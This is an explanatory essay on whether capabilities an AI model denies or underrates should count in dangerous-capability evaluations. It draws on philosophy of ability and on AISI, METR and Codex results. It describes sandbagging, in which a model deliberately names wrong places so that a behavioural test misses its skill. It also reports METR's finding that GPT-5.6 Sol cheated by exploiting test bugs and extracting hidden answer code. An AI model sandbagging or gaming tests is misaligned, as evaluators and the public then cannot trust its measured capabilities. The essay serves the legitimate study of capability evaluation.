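# Whether an AI system's unrecognised capabilities count in dangerous-capability evaluation

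## The question and the distinctions it needs

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Companies and governments run these tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and use the results when they decide whether a model is safe to release. If a model can do something that it denies being able to do, should evaluators count that capability when they judge how dangerous the model is? And if the capability leads to harm, does the denial change who is to blame?

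### What the tests are for

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of the programme, distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. Dangerous-capability evaluations test what a model can do, while alignment evaluations test its propensities, meaning whether it tends to apply its capabilities harmfully. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) keeps this division and says that propensities bear on how likely the capabilities are to cause harm.

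Many impressive skills are harmless, so evaluators need a way to identify the dangerous ones. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, Carter Musheno proposes that a capability is dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". On this view, danger depends on who uses the model as well as on the model itself. A model that explains uranium enrichment adds little to what an ordinary person could do, because that person has no centrifuges, but it might help a state that already has the facilities.

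In a dangerous-capability evaluation from December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether AI models could gain administrative control of the research section of a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Each model was given a machine connected to the network but no login credentials. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which makes sense if the aim is to learn whether a model could break in rather than whether it would agree to. However, the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, so the result is far from proof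 that they could beat a capable security team.

Shevlane and colleagues expected developers to run such tests, along with independent auditors and outside researchers to whom developers grant access. Governments now have evaluators too. AISI's American counterpart, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, recently worked with the company Scale AI on a test of chemistry questions (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). But much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026). Outsiders also depend on those companies for access. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in September that AISI would not get to test new models from either company, though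 the Zero Energy results for two OpenAI models appeared about ten weeks later.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on these evaluations. Several developers have adopted "if-then commitments" to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of capability. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its evaluations had led it to rate the Astra model "Critical" in cybersecurity, a level that requires stronger safeguards. In November it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026). Other factors also affect release decisions. OpenAI said in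 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But if evaluators don't count a capability, a company may well release a model with weaker safeguards than its own rules require.

### The photograph example

Suppose a user uploads a photo and asks a model where it was taken. The model replies that it can't tell from a picture alone. An evaluator then gives the model 100 photos and tells it to guess anyway. For 80 of them, its guess is close enough to find the spot on foot. A stalker could obviously use this ability on a few pictures from someone's social-media account.

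The model and its score are invented, but the skill is real. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models that take images as well as text. The models did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on images resembling social-media posts, so the researchers named stalking among the risks. The skill doesn't need special training. Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, gave general-purpose models single images from Google Street View, and many of the models had a median error under 300 kilometres. An error of that size identifies only a region, so these results would help a stalker much less than the imaginary model's would. The example adds the denial to these findings.

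It also fits Musheno's account of danger. The model adds nothing for someone who already recognises the street in the picture, but it gives someone who has only the picture the one thing they lack, the location, without requiring any training. *GEO-Detective* (2025), a study of AI agents that locate images, notes that ordinary users can now match accuracy that once required expertise.

Stalking is a much smaller harm than those most developers' safety frameworks cover, which are chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. But the same reasoning applies to those harms, and an example involving a photograph is easier to think about than one involving a pathogen.

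### Four ways of not recognising a capability

"The model does not recognise that it can do this" could mean at least four things. The division below is a tool for this analysis, not an established taxonomy. Words such as "deny" and "predict" describe the model's outputs and imply nothing about whether it has an inner life.

The clearest case is denial, in which a model that can locate photographs answers no when asked whether it can. Evaluators can test for this by asking the question and then measuring the model's performance. They should ask it in several wordings, since any one wording may trigger a stock reply.

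A model may also predict failure. Suppose the evaluator asks it, before it starts on the 100 photographs, how many it will place correctly. If it answers five and then places 80, it has underrated itself by 75. A forecast is as testable as a denial and more informative, because the size of its error can be measured. A model can also deny a capability without predicting failure. It might answer no to "can you tell where this is?" because it doesn't count a guess as knowledge, and still forecast that 70 of its guesses would be right. It would be odd to call that model ignorant of its capability merely because of how it interprets the word "tell".

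Another possibility is omission from planning, where the model never considers the capability when it works out how to do something. Suppose an evaluator asks it to find out which city the owner of an online profile lives in, and the profile contains several photographs. The model searches the text, finds nothing, and gives up without trying the photographs. Evaluators can observe this by reading the model's plans and recording its actions, but a single omission proves little, since the model may have had a quicker method. They would need many tasks, including some that can't be solved without the capability. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of what went into a plan. OpenAI, for one, acknowledges that a model may act on an intention it leaves out of its reasoning.

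The last claim is that nothing inside the model represents the capability. The model must contain something that links roof tiles and road markings to places, or it could not have scored 80, but that machinery is the capability itself. The question is whether the model also contains an internal state that represents the fact that it can do this. Questioning the model cannot settle the matter, because such a state might exist and never affect the answers. Researchers would have to examine the network's internal workings, and the methods for doing so remain unreliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that these methods rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead researchers who use them incorrectly. At present, evaluators could refute the claim by finding such a state, but failing to find one would not confirm it.

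It seems sensible to define an unrecognised capability by what evaluators can observe. A capability is something a model can do reliably under some conditions, whether or not it does it by default. It is unrecognised if the model denies it, underrates it or leaves it out when describing itself or planning. This definition makes no claim about the model's internal states or about how often real models have such capabilities, which has to be measured.

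### What an unrecognised capability is not

Four other situations can look much the same from outside, especially to an evaluator who has seen only the reply "I cannot tell".

| Situation | Does the model have the capability? | What marks it out | In the photograph example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised | Yes | The model denies it, underrates it or leaves it out of its plans | "I cannot tell", then 80 of 100 when told to guess |
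| Undiscovered | Yes | The evaluators have not found it | Nobody has tried telling the model to guess |
| Hidden | Yes | The model deliberately underperforms | Told to guess, it names wrong places on purpose |
| Refused | Yes | The model declines to use it | "I will not help to locate people" |
| Lacking | No | The model cannot do the task reliably under any conditions | Told to guess, it places almost none |

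An undiscovered capability is one the evaluators don't know about, whether or not the model recognises it. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly raise its performance. A capability the model doesn't recognise misleads a test most when it is also undiscovered. Evaluators who rely on the model's account of its abilities will miss the ones it doesn't recognise. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for developers discourages this reliance. As summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it commits signatories to elicitation (methods for getting a model to show its best performance) that matches what potential misusers could manage. That would include telling a model to guess, which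 any stalker could do.

When a model hides a capability, evaluators call it sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues use the word for any underperformance in tests compared with other contexts. The narrower sense, deliberate underperformance, is more useful here because it separates a model that conceals a capability from one that misjudges it. Instructing the model to guess helps to tell the two apart. A model that has only underrated itself will usually do well once it tries, whereas a sandbagging model still has the same reason to fail. This is only a rule of thumb, since a model could sandbag carelessly.

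Refusal is often hard to distinguish from inability, because "I can't help with that" can express either. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for testing openly available models, avoids this ambiguity by using multiple-choice questions and reading the probability that the model assigns to each option, so even a model that would most likely refuse gives an answer to score. Refusing also involves recognising that a request is risky, which is different from recognising a capability. Scale AI's chemistry test of roughly 30 models suggests that recognising risk is only loosely connected to behaviour, since the models usually answered questions even when they classed them as having possible harmful uses. Similarly, a model could know that it can work out where photographs were taken but give no sign of connecting this with stalking. The capability would not be unrecognised in that case,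 because the model would have failed to recognise only the danger.

In the example, the score rules out the possibility that the model lacks the capability, because nobody places 80 photographs out of 100 by luck with the whole world to choose from. Concluding from a failure that a model lacks a capability is much less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are evidence about that model with those tools and that budget, and AISI itself pointed out that better tools, bigger budgets or a human guide could improve results. The Singapore Consensus says that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

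### Two questions, not one

Whether an unrecognised capability counts towards danger depends on what could happen, and how likely it is, if people use the model or it acts by itself. Who has to answer for harm once it has occurred is a separate question, about responsibility. People easily confuse the two, perhaps because "he didn't know he could", said of a person, sounds like both a reassurance and an excuse.

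Shevlane and colleagues suggest a heuristic of treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. The heuristic makes no exception for capabilities the model denies having, so read literally, it counts them in full. But it does not distinguish between misuse and misalignment. A stalker who knows to type "guess anyway" can still use a capability the model denies. A model pursuing a goal on its own initiative may be less of a threat if it does not recognise that it could use the photographs, at least until something prompts it to try.

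Bengio and colleagues note that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices. If the stalker finds his victim with the model's help, he is to blame whether or not the model recognised its own ability. The developer's position is less clear. One developer might have asked the model whether it could locate photographs, been told no, and looked no further. Another might have told it to guess, seen it locate 80 photographs out of 100, and released it anyway. The person in the photographs was in the same danger either way, but few people would judge the two developers alike.

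## What it means to say that a model can do something

The photograph model correctly placed 80 of 100 pictures, so it can evidently locate photographs, regardless of its self-reports. Inferring a capability from a score is often harder. A model can score well without having the skill that the evaluators wanted to measure, or score badly despite having it. Evaluators need to know what it takes for a model to have a capability before they can decide whether one that the model doesn't recognise counts.

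In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer a definition that draws on a debate about human abilities dating to the early twentieth century. They don't assume that models are agents. People already talk about what an enzyme can digest or what an asteroid can destroy, so asking what a model can do doesn't commit anyone to a view about its mind.

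### Why a high score is not enough

Harding and Sharadin begin with a deliberately naive test. Evaluators choose a way to measure a skill, ask the model one question under one set of conditions, and conclude that it has the ability if it succeeds and lacks it if it fails. But a single success may be luck. If a man named Kevin looks at one vase and correctly calls it a fake, that doesn't show that he can tell Ming vases from forgeries.

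A program that ignored its input and produced words at random would have some chance of producing any text, including a perfect answer to any question, but it would be silly to credit it with every ability. So an ability requires reliable success over a range of questions, and how reliable depends on the ability. Harding and Sharadin allow that for some harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, a model's success in even one situation may be a concern.

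Kevin might also get a vase wrong because he is distracted or the light is poor, but he still has the skill. Cognitive scientists call the skill his competence and what he does on a given occasion his performance. The performance of language models varies a great deal with conditions that have little to do with the skill being tested. Models often do better when the prompt contains worked examples, and one group of researchers improved results on a set of abstract puzzles just by changing how the text was split into fragments before it reached the model.

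This raises the question of what counts as the model and what counts as its conditions. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function, which takes a list of word fragments and scores every possible next fragment. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the prompt's wording, the procedure for choosing a fragment from the scores, the developer's hidden instructions and any output filter. They admit that this division is largely a convention. But it suits the photograph case, because an evaluator who adds "guess anyway" has changed the conditions and is still testing the same model.

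Reliability and competence together suggest what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox account, on which a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of conditions. They think machine-learning researchers generally have something like this in mind. The definition of a capability given earlier is of the same kind.

They reject the orthodox account as it stands because a model can give right answers without doing the task being tested. Suppose a user tells a model, "Whatever I ask, output 57", and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it has only repeated a number. Or suppose the user tells it to answer any question with a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to output 57. Neither answer is evidence that the model can add. An evaluator could get a correct answer to every sum by writing the answer into each prompt, and on the orthodox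 account the model would then be able to add.

This happens in real evaluations too. Harding and Sharadin cite research on BERT, an early Google language model that scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on crude rules, such as accepting a conclusion if it shared enough words with the premises, and its performance dropped on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer. GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so its high score on that set was weak evidence of causal reasoning. The photograph model might have succeeded by a similar accident. If the image files still contained the GPS coordinates that phones record, and the model read them, it could place 80 pictures out of 100 and then fail on almost any picture without them.

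### Success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin's proposed remedy comes from the conditional analysis, the view that being able to do something means that one would do it if one tried. In their version, a model can do X if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds in doing X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X.

An output is directed at addition if "it is adding these numbers" predicts, better than any rival description, how the output would change if the input changed. For convenience, they describe an output directed at X as the model "trying" to do X, but they say the choice of word doesn't matter, and it doesn't refer to effort or will.

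Evaluators can test whether a model's output is an attempt at X by altering the input. The output counts as an attempt if it changes when they alter something relevant to X and stays the same when they alter something irrelevant. For example, suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but stay at 57 when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?"

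The two trick prompts fail this test in different ways. After "Whatever I ask, output 57", the model still answers 57 when 23 becomes 24, although the correct answer has changed. After the request for a random number, its answer may well change when the evaluator writes "plus" in place of the symbol, although the correct answer is the same. Evaluators can also test directly whether the model is repeating what the user told it to say, by replacing the 57 in the instruction with another number and checking whether the model gives that number instead.

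A model can also try to do something and fail. For example, a model might always give an answer that is one too low, such as 56 for 23 + 34 and 57 for 24 + 34, however the evaluator words the question. By this test, it is still trying to add.

Harding and Sharadin turn the test into a procedure for evaluators:

1. Write many questions that call for the ability.
2. Put them to the model under several sets of conditions.
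3. Check, by a method fixed in advance, whether each output is an attempt, and throw away those that aren't.
4. See how reliably the model succeeds in the outputs that remain.

If it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability. If there is no such set, it doesn't.

In practice the negative conclusion is weaker, since evaluators can only try some conditions. The number of discarded outputs also matters. If the photograph model attempts only six pictures out of 100 and places all six correctly, its perfect record is weak evidence of ability, since the six may all have shown famous landmarks. Harding and Sharadin warn more generally against claiming an ability when the model attempts the task on only a narrow range of questions.

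### Trying without self-knowledge

This definition doesn't mention what the model believes about itself. Harding and Sharadin don't discuss models that deny or underrate their own abilities, so what follows is an inference from their paper.

Once the evaluator has told the photograph model to guess, its answer changes from Lisbon to Osaka when he swaps a picture of one city for a picture of the other, but stays the same when he rewords the instruction. The outputs are therefore attempts to locate the photographs, and 80 out of 100 succeed. The model forecast only five successes and added "but I can't really tell" to every answer, but neither affects the result, because an unrecognised capability passes the test as fully as one that the model claims to have.

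The evaluator also discards the denial under this procedure. If the model replies "I cannot tell" to every picture, its reply stays the same when he swaps Lisbon for Osaka, so it isn't an attempt. A conventional score would show 100 failures, but on Harding and Sharadin's approach he has learned nothing about the ability yet and needs to find conditions that produce attempts. They think worked examples in a prompt help partly by getting the model to attempt the right task. Asking a model to reason step by step instead raises its chance of success at a task it is already attempting. Telling the model to "guess anyway" seems to work like the worked examples.

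Some denials are harder to classify. A model might reply "I cannot tell" only to pictures of bare walls and empty fields, and name a place for every other picture. That reply depends on the picture, and it looks more like good judgement than ignorance. Evaluators would have to decide beforehand whether to count it as a failed attempt or as no attempt.

One might object that trying involves some belief about what one can do, since people seldom try things they are certain are impossible. But Harding and Sharadin say they are using a thinner notion of trying than the one in the philosophy of action. The objection is stronger if, as many philosophers believe, explaining behaviour by its aim always requires an inner state, such as a desire for some end together with a belief about how to achieve it. The model might then need an internal state that connects the tiles and tramlines in the picture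 with the answer "Lisbon". That state would be about Lisbon, so the model could have it with no estimate, or an inaccurate one, of how often its answers are right.

### Limits of the behavioural test

Harding and Sharadin concede that their test has several weaknesses. One is that it looks only at behaviour, so it can't distinguish between two abilities that would produce the same behaviour under all conditions. Their example is understanding language and being sensitive to which words tend to occur together. This limitation seems acceptable for judging danger. If a model reliably names the right street, the person who lives there is no safer if the model doesn't really understand geography.

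The test is also coarse. It needs some changes that are relevant to the task and others that aren't, but in translation, for instance, almost any change to a sentence changes the correct answer. Identifying a city from a photograph raises a similar difficulty. Rewording the instruction is harmless, but cropping the picture might remove the one lamp post that identified the city. If the answer then changed, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the model had read the original scene properly or had guessed. It can also be unclear how much evaluators must reword a question to rule out a memorised answer.

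A more serious problem is that the same behaviour can have more than one explanation. Harding and Sharadin accept this, and add that models are too opaque for evaluators to make the assumptions they would make about human subjects. Suppose, to use an example that is not theirs, that a sandbagging model works out where each picture was taken and then deliberately names another city, giving Oslo for Lisbon and Lima for Osaka. Its answers change with the picture and stay the same when the evaluator rewords the question. The behavioural test therefore counts them as failed attempts to locate the photographs. An evaluator who followed the procedure exactly would find no sign of the ability, even though the model was using it in every answer.

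The definition still holds in this case, because the best explanation of those answers is that the model is avoiding the truth. Harding and Sharadin present the behavioural test as only one way of applying their definition, and they expect evaluators to sometimes need to examine a model's internal workings, although the methods for this are still unreliable. An evaluator might also notice that the model gets even the Eiffel Tower wrong, which is hard to explain by a lack of skill. A model that merely underrates its abilities is much less of a problem for the test, because when it does try, it doesn't avoid the right answer.

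The definition has a separate problem with a model trained to refuse so perfectly that it never attempts the task under any conditions. Such a model is like a person who cannot bring himself to act.

### The model and the product

Most people use a model only through a product in which the developer has already set the hidden instructions and filters, so it is important to ask whether an ability belongs to the model in general or to the model as people will use it.

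Philosophers draw a similar distinction between people's generic and specific abilities. A baseball player may be able to hit home runs in general, which is a generic ability, without being able to hit one on the next pitch, which is a specific one. The definition above is meant for generic abilities, but Harding and Sharadin adapt it to abilities they call deployment-specific. Evaluators choose questions like those the model will receive in use, hold fixed whatever users can't alter, and consider only changes to the input that could really occur. For a commercial chatbot, usually only the wording of the prompt can vary.

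Real filters miss some harmful outputs, but suppose a developer adds one that catches every harmful output of a certain kind. Harding and Sharadin say that the model keeps its generic ability to produce such output but lacks the ability when deployed with the filter, which masks it. They compare the model to a person who can't break a vase wrapped in thick bubble wrap but is still able to break vases.

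The distinction between generic and deployment-specific abilities shows why the photograph model's denial offers so little protection. A perfect filter on place names would stop a stalker from getting locations through the company's website. He could use the ability only if somebody removed the filter or the developer released the model for anyone to run. The model's reply of "I cannot tell" is a weaker barrier because he can reword the prompt. So the model has the deployment-specific ability as well as the generic one. AISI's test on the simulated network came closer to measuring a generic ability because the safeguards were switched off. Its result alone doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get the same models to do.

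Conversely, Harding and Sharadin point out that a model which has memorised its answers lacks the generic ability but may have the specific one, provided it is only asked familiar questions. Kevin could work for an auctioneer who only showed him vases he had seen before. Evaluators therefore shouldn't always be reassured to find that a dangerous model's success was "coincidental". A model that had only memorised the streets of one city couldn't locate photographs in general, but it would still be useful to a stalker in that city.

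Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware by using a model that couldn't create it alone. Harding and Sharadin leave abilities of this kind for other work, but dangerous-capability evaluations often need to measure them, because even a full account of the model's own abilities would leave out part of the danger.

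### An earlier definition of latent capacity

AI researchers had already tried to define abilities that a model doesn't show. An appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, calls a model capable of a task if it has the "(possibly latent) capacity" to perform it. A model meets this definition if somebody can get it to do the task by rewording the prompt, fine-tuning it on far less data than its original training used, altering its internals, or using another technique that draws on abilities already in the model. A model also meets the definition if it is capable of a different task that it could not do without the ability in question.

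The researchers wanted the definition for a study of misalignment. They counted a model as misaligned if it gave a worse output than the user wanted, even though it was capable of producing the better one and of telling which the user wanted. To look for cases, they took 158 programming problems and wrote subtly faulty solutions to 30 of them. They then showed Codex three solved examples before each new problem, with either correct or faulty solutions.

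Codex wrote worse code after the faulty examples than after good ones, and the gap was larger for larger models. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. The researchers concluded that it was capable of better code than it wrote after the faulty examples. They thought confusion caused by those examples was unlikely to be a large factor, because the model's training data contained plenty of poor code. They thought Codex was better described as "trying" to continue the text it was given than as trying to help the user. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, much of the faulty code was perhaps not an attempt at correct code.

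Neither definition depends on what the model would say about itself, so an unrecognised capability can satisfy both. But the definitions differ in some cases. Suppose a model never names the place in a photograph, even when told to guess, but can reliably give the time of sunset there on any date. If it needs the location to do this, it has the capacity to work out locations under the 2021 definition. Harding and Sharadin's definition would also require outputs directed at locating the picture, and there may be none. Evaluators would have to be confident that the model couldn't find the sunset time without the location, which is hard to establish from outside. Even then, a stalker who wants an address may get only the sunset time from a model that uses the location internally but can't be made to state it.

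The 2021 definition is also somewhat circular. It depends on separating techniques that draw out an ability from techniques that add one, but gives no rule for doing so. Harding and Sharadin avoid some of the difficulty by treating a fine-tuned model as a new model, whose success is only indirect evidence about the old one. The Codex researchers acknowledge in a footnote that their definition has various problems and subtleties, but they don't describe them.

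### Scoring runs in which a model cheats

An evaluation from June 2026 shows how greatly the choice of definition can change a published result. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures them by their "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its staff estimate how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. They run the model six times on each task and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work unattended.

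METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software set-up. Cheating here meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR usually marks such runs as failures, but it also calculated the results with them counted as successes and with them left out.

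The choice of rule affects the score. Suppose a model makes ten runs at a task. It succeeds without cheating in three, fails without cheating in two and cheats in five. The second column below gives this hypothetical model's success rate under each rule, and the last two columns give METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate in the invented example | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
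|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 3 of 10 (30%) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 3 of 5 (60%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 8 of 10 (80%) | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't discuss Harding and Sharadin's analysis, but this report applies it to METR's figures. A run in which the model copies a hidden answer resembles the reply to "Whatever I ask, output 57". The result is correct, but the best explanation is that the model was finding the answer key rather than solving the problem. Evaluators could test this by planting a wrong answer in the hidden file and leaving the task unchanged. The model's answer would stay the same if it was solving the problem, but would reproduce the mistake if it was copying.

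On this reading, counting the cheating runs as successes repeats the error of the orthodox account, because it credits the model with a skill it didn't use in those runs. Counting them as failures is also wrong, because they were never attempts. Harding and Sharadin's procedure would discard them, so 71 hours is the estimate closest in principle to what they recommend.

These results don't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol could manage 71-hour tasks. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Harding and Sharadin advise caution in this situation, because the model made genuine attempts on too narrow a range of tasks. The discarded runs also may not be a random sample. If the model tended to cheat on tasks that it couldn't do honestly, leaving those runs out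 would overstate its ability. METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and based this on other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI.

METR's task suite was unreliable for time horizons above 16 hours. Its staff have since published more results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer. These tasks should help measure longer time horizons, but evaluators will still have to decide how to score a model that cheats on them.

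Evaluators should not throw the cheating runs away altogether. Finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is itself a skill, close to those that cybersecurity evaluations look for. The cheating runs count as attempts to use that skill, and many of them may be successful. An evaluator could reasonably leave them out of an estimate of how well GPT-5.6 Sol writes software and still count them when judging whether it can break into computer systems.

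## Whether one can do what one does not know one can do

Harding and Sharadin's definition leaves out what a model believes about itself. This might seem wrong, because ignorance sometimes appears to make people unable to do things. In *Ability and possibility*, Schwarz (2020) describes Maisy, who wants to open a safe but doesn't know that the combination is 448-961-5237. "Maisy can open the safe" sounds false, even though she could dial that number as easily as any other and dialling it would open the safe.

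This is a puzzle for a standard view in linguistics, on which "can" expresses possibility. On that view, a person can do something if she does it in at least one possible situation that matches the real one in the relevant respects, such as her physical condition and surroundings. There is such a situation in which Maisy dials 448-961-5237. She also opens the safe in that situation, so the view seems to imply that she can open it.

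### Two readings of "can"

Schwarz's solution is to distinguish a weaker and a stronger reading of "can". On the weaker reading, Maisy can open the safe "effectively", because she can do something that would in fact amount to opening it. On the stronger reading, she can't open it "transparently", because she can't, roughly, open it just by deciding to.

The two readings are easier to hear in another of his examples. Charley can play the *Moonlight Sonata* but doesn't know that it is Eddie's favourite piece. In one sense he can obviously play Eddie's favourite piece, but in another he can't, because if Eddie asked for his favourite piece, Charley wouldn't know what to play.

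Schwarz thinks the stronger reading matters because it is connected to advice and obligation. If opening the safe would prevent a tragedy, someone who knew the combination could sensibly tell Maisy to dial it, but telling her to open the safe would be useless, and blaming her for not opening it would be unfair.

Although transparent ability involves knowledge, Schwarz holds that people can have it even when they think they can't do the thing in question. Dotty can open the only door in the room she is in, but she thinks she can't because she wrongly believes it is locked. The first version of his definition requires a person to know which decision would produce the act, assuming the act is in her power at all. Dotty meets this condition because she knows what to do if the door will open. Maisy doesn't, because she wouldn't know what to dial even if somebody assured her that she had the power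 to open the safe.

Dotty's position changes if there are three doors. She believes that all of them are locked, but one isn't. If she tries a locked one, an alarm will sound and the unlocked one will lock too. Telling her that she can leave would no longer help, because she wouldn't know which door to choose. Schwarz says that she can leave only by luck.

His final version replaces knowledge with justified belief. The act must result from a decision that would justify the person's belief that she will succeed, again assuming that success is in her power. The justification has to come with the decision. If Maisy were connected to a brain scanner that signalled whenever she was about to dial the right number, she would know that she was opening the safe as she did it, but it would still sound false to say that she can open it.

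The person doesn't have to be confident in the belief. Schwarz mentions in a footnote that a man could count as able to recite the first ten digits of pi if he thought the correct sequence 40% likely and every other sequence much less likely. Transparent ability doesn't require skill either. If a time traveller tells a novice darts player that her next throw will hit the bullseye, she has the transparent ability to hit it, even though she normally struggles to hit the board.

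### Not knowing how and not knowing whether

Suppose a singer believes she can't sing a high C, but she sings it cleanly every time her teacher leads her up a scale without naming the notes. Suppose also that her doubts don't affect her voice, since a fear strong enough to stop her from singing would raise a different problem.

Maisy and the singer might both say "I can't", but for different reasons. Maisy knows that some number would open the safe and that she could dial it, but she doesn't know which number, so she lacks a method and would almost certainly fail if she tried. The singer would succeed using the same method she uses for the notes below, but she wrongly believes it won't work.

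Encouragement distinguishes the singer from Maisy. Hearing "You can do it, just try" gives the singer the only thing she was missing but doesn't help Maisy. On Schwarz's account, the singer is like Dotty with one door, so she can reach the note transparently even while she denies that she can.

### Actions that are practically available

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, reach a similar verdict about cases like Maisy's by revising the conditional analysis, which Harding and Sharadin adapted for models. On the revised version, a person can do X if there is some "practically available" action, not necessarily X itself, such that she would do X if she tried to do that action. A good golfer who has just missed an easy shot may still have been able to make it, because he would have made it if he had tried to aim to the right of a certain tree.

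For Mandelkern and colleagues, an action is usually practically available to a person if she could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing X, or of not doing X. Among other things, she has to know that it is such a way. Their main example is Lizzie, who has one chance to press one of 100 buttons and doesn't know that the seventh would win her a prize. She can certainly press the seventh button, but because she doesn't know it would win, pressing it isn't available to her as a way of winning, and "Lizzie can win the prize" isn't clearly true. They don't call the sentence clearly false either, and suggest that it may have no definite truth value.

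They use a higher-stakes case to make the intuition clearer. If one of the 100 buttons turned on the autopilot of a falling plane and the others ignited the fuel, the crew would be right to hold Lizzie accountable for answering "I can!" when they asked for help.

However, a bystander who knew about the seventh button could truly say, "Lizzie can win, she just has to push the seventh button." To explain this, Mandelkern and colleagues distinguish a subjective reading, which depends on what the person knows about her situation, from an objective one, which depends on all the relevant facts. The objective reading still requires skill. Suppose Smith, an expert darts player, and Susie, a small child, are both using darts that are heavier than usual, and neither has noticed. Smith can hit the bullseye, since he just has to compensate for the weight. It isn't clearly true that Susie can, because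 no throw she could attempt would be sure to hit it.

Schwarz doubts that this distinction explains his two readings. If it did, supplying the missing information should make the claim about Maisy true. But "If the combination is 448-961-5237, then Maisy can open the safe" still sounds false.

Mandelkern and colleagues don't discuss the singer, but on their objective reading she can reach the note, since she would reach it if she tried. The subjective reading is harder to apply, because an action is available to her only if she could reasonably decide on it. They remark that there is something in bad faith about trying to do what you believe you can't. If the singer is sure that her voice will crack in front of an audience, she may have no good reason to attempt the note, and on this reading it might then be false that she can sing it. That seems wrong, since nobody would say that Dotty can't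 open the door just because she expects it to be locked.

### Kittle's objections

Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that the conditional analysis fails even with this revision. In an old counterexample, Larry has a phobia of red sweets. He would take one if he tried, but the phobia stops him from trying. Mandelkern and colleagues answer that taking a sweet isn't practically available to Larry, because he couldn't reasonably decide to do it. Kittle replies that if Larry didn't know he had the phobia, he could decide in favour of taking a sweet and still be unable to try. Their account would then wrongly imply that he can take one. Larry's mistake is the reverse of the singer's, since he thinks he can do something that he can't.

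Kittle thinks the underlying problem is circularity. Philosophers who use trying in this way usually treat it as acting with a certain aim, so asking whether Larry can try is again asking what he can do. If practical availability doesn't explain what it takes to be able to try, cases like Larry's refute the account. If it does, it is already an analysis of ability, and the part about what would happen if one tried is unnecessary. Mandelkern and colleagues say they aim only to clarify ability, not to reduce it to something else, but Kittle doesn't think this helps. His argument seems strong against their account as a definition. It is much weaker against what they say about Lizzie, who has no trouble trying and lacks only information.

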